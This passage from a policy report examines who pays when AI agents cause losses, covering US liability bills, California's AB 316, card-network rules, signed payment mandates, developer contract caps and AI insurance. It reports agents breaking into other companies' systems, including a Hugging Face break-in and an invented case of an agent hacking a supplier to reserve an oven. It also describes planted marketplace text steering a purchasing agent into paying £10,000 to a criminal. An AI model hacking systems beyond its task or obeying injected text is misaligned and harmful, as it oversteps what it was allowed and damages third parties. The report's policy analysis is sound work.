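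A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This is close to ordinary negligence. It would fill the gap that Weil describes, because nobody at the company would have to intend a break-in. The words "should have known" matter because a developer could otherwise avoid liability by never testing what its models can do.

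The test for operators is much harder for a victim to meet. According to 葉, the operator must know that its agent will recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Roll Call reports that Hawley described this as liability for "reckless deployment", which would normally mean that the operator was aware of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. By either account, an operator that was only careless would owe nothing under the bill.

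OpenAI was both developer and operator in the Hugging Face case, so a court could apply the easier legal test to it. The parties would dispute whether the safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI would say that a test of maximum hacking ability requires turning some of them off, and the victim would reply that doing so makes strict containment more important.

In a case like Meta's, a careless outside tester could escape liability under the bill. The tester would count as the operator, and a misconfiguration is normally a mistake rather than a risk that somebody knowingly took. Meta would be liable only if its own safeguards were unreasonable. A court might find that a developer should check its tester's arrangements, but if the court didn't, neither company would pay.

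Murphy has said that executives could face prison. If a company could never pay for the worst harm its agents might do, the threat of prison can deter it when civil damages don't. But criminal cases need proof beyond reasonable doubt and a prosecutor willing to bring them, so few companies are likely to face one.

### Trahan's CLAIM Act

In early October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which focuses on developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the bill aims to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

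The Hugging Face case would be much simpler under that rule. The company would have to show that OpenAI's agents caused its losses, and nobody would need to examine what OpenAI's staff knew or which safeguards were reasonable. The developer would bear the 20 of harm that careful firms still cause in the numerical model. Hugging Face would still need some evidence of what the agents did, and much of it is in OpenAI's records, which is one reason Delangue's request for them matters.

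Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. Graham describes the Hawley–Murphy bill as introduced, while LaCasse, writing a day later, refers only to plans to introduce it. Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee mostly emphasised competition with China rather than liability. Like the AI LEAD Act, both proposals will have to start over in January 2027, when Trahan and Murphy will be in the majority and Hawley in the minority.

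Other bills in Congress don't divide losses between developers and deployers. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed security standards for AI agents, as Sabin (2026) reports in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*. A separate bill by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for advanced AI.

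### What would change testing and containment

Supporters of the Senate proposal argue that making both makers and users liable would give companies more reason to prevent attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The CLAIM Act draft fits best for tests inside a developer. A strictly liable firm has reason to spend the ideal amount on both training and containment without a court having to set a standard. An internal test has no separate deployer, so the usual objection that the deployer would stop taking care doesn't apply.

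The Hawley–Murphy bill could produce the same spending if courts set the standard correctly and caught enough violations. Suppose the law required a firm to spend 9 on each kind of care and made it pay for the harm only when a court caught it spending less. A firm that neglected both would save on both, so complying would be cheaper only if courts caught careless firms at least one time in four. When the developer and deployer were separate, one time in six was enough.

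That rate depends on somebody reporting the break-ins. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but Anthropic and Meta announced their own cases, and some victims may never learn that an agent was in their systems. Either bill could lead companies to disclose less, because announcing a break-in would expose them to liability. Senator Ruben Gallego complained at the September hearing that the industry had no mandatory reporting of rogue models. Either bill would work better with a duty to report break-ins and a separate penalty for hiding them.

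Liability could discourage tests that benefit the public. A developer might avoid a dangerous test and release a model whose abilities it understood less well. Both proposals limit that risk because they would also make the developer liable for what the model did after release. The developer would still have a reason to run a test that costs little compared with the later damage it could prevent.

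### A deployer with a finished product

The two federal proposals would do little to make an ordinary deployer more careful. For example, a travel agency might never read the records of an agent it rents, even though the agent sometimes tries to get around websites' access controls. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the agency is safer not reading them, because doing so could give it the knowledge that makes it liable. A "should have known" test for operators would remove that advantage, but it would also expose consumers to liability, and they can't be expected to read an agent's records. The bill could avoid this by applying the test only to businesses.

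Like other rules that make the developer pay for everything, the CLAIM Act draft would give a deployer little reason to take care unless state negligence law still applied to the deployer or its contract with the developer required care.

AB 316 affects deployers more directly, since it covers anyone who "used" the AI. For example, a travel agency in California can't defend itself in court by saying that its agent decided on its own to break into an airline's system. The airline can argue that the agency was careless if it gave the agent more access than the job required, but the agency can still argue that it could not have foreseen the break-in. The statute therefore gives deployers more reason to take care only where ordinary negligence law already gives them some.

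### The £10,000 payment

In the invented case, planted text on a marketplace page led a shop's purchasing agent to send £10,000 to a criminal. The Hawley–Murphy bill wouldn't help, because the agent didn't hack anyone. The CLAIM Act draft could help the shop's customer if the shop went bankrupt, since she is outside the contract between the shop and the developer. She might then collect £10,000 from the developer, if the final text covered purely financial loss. The shop would have a weaker claim as the developer's own customer. In California, AB 316 would stop both companies from blaming the agent, but a jury could still put 60% of the fault on the shop, 30% on the developer and 10% on the marketplace. (These figures ignore the immunity that American platforms often have for other people's content.)

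With a small change, the story becomes the kind of case the sponsors had in mind. The oven has sold out, so the agent breaks into a supplier's ordering system to reserve one, and the supplier spends £10,000 on repairs. The shop did not know its agent could do this. The table treats each federal proposal as the only law that applies and assumes that California courts would allow a negligence claim for this loss.

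| Rule and facts | Supplier bears | Shop bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill, developer lacked reasonable safeguards | £0 | £0 | £10,000 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, developer had reasonable safeguards | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |
| CLAIM Act draft, with or without reasonable safeguards | £0 | £0 | £10,000 |
| California negligence law and AB 316, shop 60% at fault and developer 40% | £0 | £6,000 | £4,000 |
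| The same, but neither was careless | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |

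## Contracts, card rules and insurance when an agent makes a purchase

While the bills are pending in Congress, private agreements determine who bears most losses from an agent's ordinary mistakes. Suppose a woman tells a shopping agent to buy her a refundable flight for under $500. The agent buys a nonrefundable $480 ticket, and she then has to cancel the trip. Nobody stole anything, and the airline provided the ticket the agent ordered.

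The loss could fall on the customer, the airline, the bank that issued her card, the company that offers the agent (which payment firms call the agent's provider), or the developer whose model the provider rents. No American statute determines which of them bears it.

### When a wrong purchase counts as authorised

A consumer who loses $480 because her agent made a payment she did not intend will probably complain to her bank first. If she paid by debit card, the federal rule that applies is Regulation E, which limits a consumer's losses when somebody, such as a thief, uses her account without authority. But according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a consumer who gives an agent her card details so that it can pay is presumed to have authorised its payments, even those she did not intend. She therefore bears the $480 loss.

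FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* is a little less certain about the law but predicts much the same result. Regulation E classifies payments as authorised or unauthorised, and has no category for a payment where the consumer gave the agent real authority and the agent exceeded it. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, also warns that the limit on consumers' losses may not apply when agents are involved.

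Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, gives her more protection. The payment probably still counts as authorised, because the agent needs only "apparent" authority, which it has if her own conduct gave others reason to think it could buy. But she can dispute goods or services that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The airline will reply that it sold the ticket the agent asked for. Goodwin thinks merchants will lose many of these disputes in practice, and that shoppers who just dislike what an agent chose will be tempted to describe it as a failed delivery. A merchant with too many disputes can face penalties or lose its ability to take cards.

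Businesses get less protection than consumers. A bank can generally hold its customer to a commercial payment order or wire transfer that nobody authorised, provided the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

The hardest disputes will be over things the shopper never mentioned. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the passenger stated but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger never said she needed enough time to make the connection, because a human travel agent would not need to be told.

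### What the card networks require

Card rules divide payments into those a customer makes in person or online and those a merchant takes later under an earlier agreement. FBT Gibbons points out that an agent's purchase fits neither category, because the customer is no longer present and the agent may have picked a merchant she has never dealt with. The usual online security check also fails. It judges whether a purchase looks genuine from as many as 150 pieces of data, such as typing rhythm and location, but an agent running in a data centre has no typing rhythm and can't read a code sent to the customer's phone.

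Visa has gone furthest in writing new rules. Its public rulebook has expressly covered agents' purchases since April 2026. Mastercard's has not mentioned them, and the company has relied on separate programmes such as Agent Pay. Visa requires the agent's provider to register, verify the shopper's instructions, enforce spending controls that match them and keep records. The agent pays with a token, a substitute card number that works only in the permitted circumstances.

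If somebody impersonates the shopper, the issuing bank generally carries the fraud risk, provided that the agent and token passed their checks, according to Suresh, who runs the agent business at the payment processor Worldpay (*Agentic commerce liability is still being written*). For a mistaken purchase, Visa's rules instead make the cardholder responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", as quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*. Neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public dispute guide has a category for an agent's error, so a dispute over one has to fit an older category, such as goods that weren't as described.

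The provider supplies the token and the instructions but has no role in authorising or settling the payment, according to TinyFish's *Four Stories About the Same Purchase*. It therefore has no formal place in the dispute, even though it is the company best able to explain the wrong ticket. Jack Forestell, Visa's product chief, has said the question is still whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it properly. In this case, the consumer didn't intend the purchase, but the airline processed it properly.

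So the card system gives the provider little direct financial reason to make its agent more accurate. The provider could lose its registration, and Goodwin notes that following the network's rules doesn't protect it from a customer's claim for breach of contract. But few people will sue over $480. Visa already has the register and records it would need to charge providers for proven errors, which would put some of the cost on the firm that can reduce it. Visa's consultants write that purchases with no human present need new "liability frameworks".

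### What a signed mandate proves

Several companies are trying to make the shopper's instructions provable. The most fully described scheme is Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2. Its main tool is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what the agent may do. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase with the shopper absent works like this:

1. The agent drafts her limits, such as the destination, a refundable fare and a maximum of $500. One mandate covers what it may buy and a linked one covers what it may pay.
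2. She reads and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model. The mandates name the agent's own key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The agent finds a ticket, and the airline signs a description of exactly what it is selling.
4. The agent signs a final version of both mandates, tied to that description.
5. The airline checks the ticket against each of her limits on the purchase. The firm that holds her card details, and the card network if there is one, check the payment. If anything doesn't match, they refuse.

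The checks must also run on ordinary code, so a persuasive web page can't change their result. The agent can't use the same mandate for a second purchase unless the seller rejected the first.

What the record proves about the $480 ticket depends on whether the agent wrote "refundable" into the mandate. If the agent included the word, the airline's software should have refused the sale, and the record counts against the airline if the sale went through. If the agent left the word out and the buyer signed without noticing, the record shows that she approved terms the ticket meets. Her signature then makes her responsible for the agent's mistake. Reading the mandate carefully would protect her, but people use shopping agents largely to avoid that kind of work.

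AP2 doesn't determine who pays, and the current version leaves dispute resolution out of its scope. The previous version suggested that the user, the merchant or the issuer should nearly always be accountable. The agent would be accountable only when one of its crucial decisions was wrong, for instance after a criminal had taken it over. This was meant as a guide, since each payment network writes its own liability rules.

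Even so, a mandate makes some failures very easy to catch, and any fault rule depends on catching them. It helps catch failures by the merchant and the shopper much more than those by the provider, whose error lies in how the agent understood the shopper. TinyFish makes a similar criticism of Visa's requirement to keep order confirmations for 120 days, because they record what the agent bought but not why.

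Other schemes address parts of the same problem. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is designed to work with AP2, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants tell approved agents from bots, and FBT Gibbons describes it as rejecting a purchase that goes beyond the shopper's limits. A protocol from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe issues a token that works for only one merchant and one total. A bank may still see what an agent spent but not what the shopper allowed, and panellists at a banking conference in November discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026)).

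### A card company that offers to pay

American Express announced in April 2026 that it would cover some mistakes made by AI agents, Fortune (2026) reports. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the main conditions. The customer must have a US credit card issued by American Express. The agent must be registered and must have sent the company the purchase instructions that the customer approved. If the purchase departs from those instructions, the customer must first try to return the item, and can then claim the full price and other reasonable costs. The company described this as a future benefit and kept the right to change the terms.

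Claims may fail where the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" hotel. This gives shoppers a reason to be specific, but it also excludes many of the cases where an agent's judgment matters most, including Goodwin's one-hour connection, unless the passenger had set a minimum connection time.

The published conditions contain nothing about recovering the money from the agent's provider. If American Express absorbs the cost, the provider saves no money by making its agent more accurate, though American Express can still decide which agents to register. The promise to pay could still make sense for American Express, because it may win more business than it costs. In a Worldpay survey that Suresh cites, 95% of consumers had at least one concern about shopping through agents, and half said fraud protections would make them trust it more. Suresh also points out that the promise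 protects the cardholder but doesn't settle what losses the merchant absorbs.

None of these protections apply if the agent pays in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website instantly without human involvement. The shopper has no right to reverse the payment. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze or reverse transactions, but they usually do so only at the request of a court or the police.

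| How she paid for the $480 ticket | Who probably bears it, before any claim against the provider |
|---|---|
| Debit card | The shopper |
| Credit card, no record of her instructions | The airline, if her bank accepts the dispute |
| Credit card, signed mandate that doesn't mention refunds | The shopper |
| Credit card, signed mandate that requires a refundable fare | The airline, which should have refused the sale |
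| American Express, registered agent, same instruction | American Express, once its protection is available |
| Stablecoin | The shopper |

### What the AI AGENT Act leaves open

The shopper's remaining claim is against the provider, and a Senate bill would strengthen her position without settling it. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. It would require large online platforms to open their services to agents that users have authorised, and providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission.

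The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) places duties on agents that would help her argue that the ticket was wrong. An agent must not act against "the directions or reasonable expectations of the user", must show the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and must keep records that the user can see. "Reasonable expectations" could cover the one-hour connection, which a signed mandate would miss. No contract or terms of service can waive or limit these duties.

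But the FTC would enforce them, and the draft creates no right for a shopper to sue. The draft attributes violations to the provider for enforcement when they form "a pattern or practice", so one wrong ticket wouldn't be enough. It also sets up a group of agencies to propose ways to prevent harm from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake", but this covers only harm to businesses and the government.

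The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the introduced bill doesn't address how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share a loss when a properly identified agent exceeds its authority. The firm gives the example of an agent that is asked to "book a good hotel in New York" and makes a far more expensive booking than the user expected. The ban on waivers also might not prohibit a cap on damages, since a provider could argue that the cap limits what it pays without changing its duty.

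### What the provider can recover from the developer

One ticket isn't worth a lawsuit, but a fault in a model can cause the same misreading repeatedly. If that misreading spoils about 4,170 purchases at $480 each and the provider has to refund them all, the provider owes roughly $2 million. It will want to recover that money from the model's developer, and their contract will probably decide how much it gets.

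In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic both excluded indirect losses, such as lost profits, and in most cases limited damages to the fees a customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Both companies also offered an indemnity against claims that their service infringed intellectual property, but that doesn't cover an agent buying the wrong ticket. Payment companies use similar terms. Visa has a product that lets businesses set spending limits on their cards, and it disclaims liability, as far as the law allows, for "any failure of authorization controls to block or allow a card transaction". A business that sets a limit therefore bears the loss if the limit fails.

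If the provider pays the developer $60,000 a year and the contract caps liability at a year's fees, the provider recovers at most $60,000 of the $2 million, or 3%, and bears at least $1.94 million itself. If the cap applies to all claims in a year combined, the provider recovers nothing for a second accident that year.

In the two-firm model, a developer that bears 3% of every loss spends about £700 a year on care, when the ideal is £9,000. The other firm bears 97% and spends almost the ideal amount, but it can't repair the AI model. The total cost is £77,500, about twice the lowest possible.

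There is still a good case for the cap. A developer that sells access for $60,000 a year may not know whether a deployer is using the model to sort recipes or buy plane tickets. If one such deployer in a hundred causes a $2 million loss each year, a developer without a cap would have to add $20,000 to everyone's bill, a third more, and the recipe company might leave. The deployer knows what is at stake, so it can limit what the agent buys, test the model on its own tasks or pay extra for a higher cap. English courts accepted a version of this reasoning in 1854, in *Hadley v Baxendale*. A carrier that delivered a mill's broken shaft late didn't owe the mill its lost profits, because nobody had told the carrier that the mill would stand idle.

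The argument assumes that the customer can bargain. Goodwin observes that large merchants can use contracts to shift the risk of disputed purchases to the agent's provider, while smaller ones are less likely to have the leverage to do so. A small company that rents a model usually accepts the standard terms or goes elsewhere, and other providers may well have the same liability cap. It also can't judge what a higher cap is worth, because it can't see how safe the model is. A cap based on fees hurts small customers most when their losses are large compared with what they pay.

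Such terms don't bind consumers outside the contract, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in a quote in Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). For instance, a court has allowed discrimination claims to proceed directly against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers. But most victims will go first to the business they dealt with, and they lose too if a cap leaves that business with a debt it can't pay. The EU's product directive and the two developer-first American proposals override some of these terms, mostly to protect injured people rather than the businesses they dealt with.

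Contracts are therefore a reasonable way to divide a loss between two large companies that both understand the agent, but they work much less well for a small shop or for a stranger the agent harms.

### What insurance adds

A deployer can try to insure against losses it can't recover from the developer, but ordinary business policies are becoming less reliable for this. Verisk, which writes standard wording that many American insurers use, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. A company whose existing policy covers its agent may therefore lose that coverage at renewal.

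Some companies now offer specialist insurance for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for AI tools that perform worse than expected. It assesses a model before covering it. A policy could pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% at the start of the policy to 85%, but not for a single wrong answer from a chatbot still performing at 95%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched the same year, links insurance for agents to an audit against its own safety standard.

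Both approaches make cover depend on a safety check, which is different from lowering the price whenever a firm becomes safer. In the numerical model, a firm with full insurance at a flat price bears none of the harm and spends nothing on care. If the insurer could see the firm's precautions and set the price equal to the expected harm, each improvement would save the firm the full reduction in that harm, and it would spend the ideal £9,000. With a flat price and an excess of 10% of each loss, it would spend about £2,200.

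Insurers are not yet close to charging the ideal price. They normally work out what to charge from years of claims, but agents have produced few claims, and the models they run on change every few months. For now, a simple condition is more practical, such as refusing cover to a company that lets its agent spend without a payment limit. Such a condition works like the list of duties on Singapore's banks and has the same strength and weakness.

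Insurers could put more pressure on model developers than individual shops can. A single shop has no bargaining power over a developer's liability cap, but an insurer that covers thousands of shops can see which models lead to the most claims and charge more to shops that use them. Developers of unsafe models would then lose customers, even if their contracts never made them pay for the harm.

### The £10,000 payment

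In the hypothetical case, a fraudulent marketplace page led a shop's purchasing agent to send £10,000 to a criminal for kitchen equipment. The payment method now matters more than how carefully anyone recorded the agent's instructions.

If the shop's agent paid the criminal by card and nothing arrived, the shop can dispute the charge for non-delivery, whether or not the agent had authority. Because the criminal has gone, the loss should pass to the bank or processor that let the criminal accept cards. Card networks generally hold that bank or processor responsible for merchants who can't pay. If the agent paid by bank transfer or stablecoin, the card rules don't apply.

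An AP2 mandate would have helped only if the shop had set tight limits. A maximum of £500 or a list of approved suppliers would have blocked the payment. A mandate to buy kitchen equipment from any seller for up to £10,000 would have allowed it, because the criminal's offer met those terms and the criminal, as the seller, was responsible for checking the purchase.

Now suppose the agent paid by transfer, neither bank owes a refund, and the marketplace's terms rule out any claim against it. The shop pays the developer £50 a month, or £600 a year. A court finds that the developer broke the contract by not disclosing its test results and is responsible for 30% of the loss, or £3,000. If the contract caps the developer's liability at a year's fees, the shop collects only £600, which is 6% of what it lost. A bigger customer that had negotiated a £6,000 cap would collect the whole £3,000.

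| Payment, contract and insurance | Shop bears | Developer bears | Somebody else bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card, and the dispute succeeds | £0 | £0 | £10,000 (criminal's card processor) |
| Transfer, no cap | £7,000 | £3,000 | £0 |
| Transfer, cap of a year's fees | £9,400 | £600 | £0 |
| Transfer, contract excludes this kind of loss | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |
| The same, with insurance that covers the agent and a £1,000 excess | £1,000 | £0 | £9,000 (insurer) |
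| The same, with a policy that excludes AI | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |
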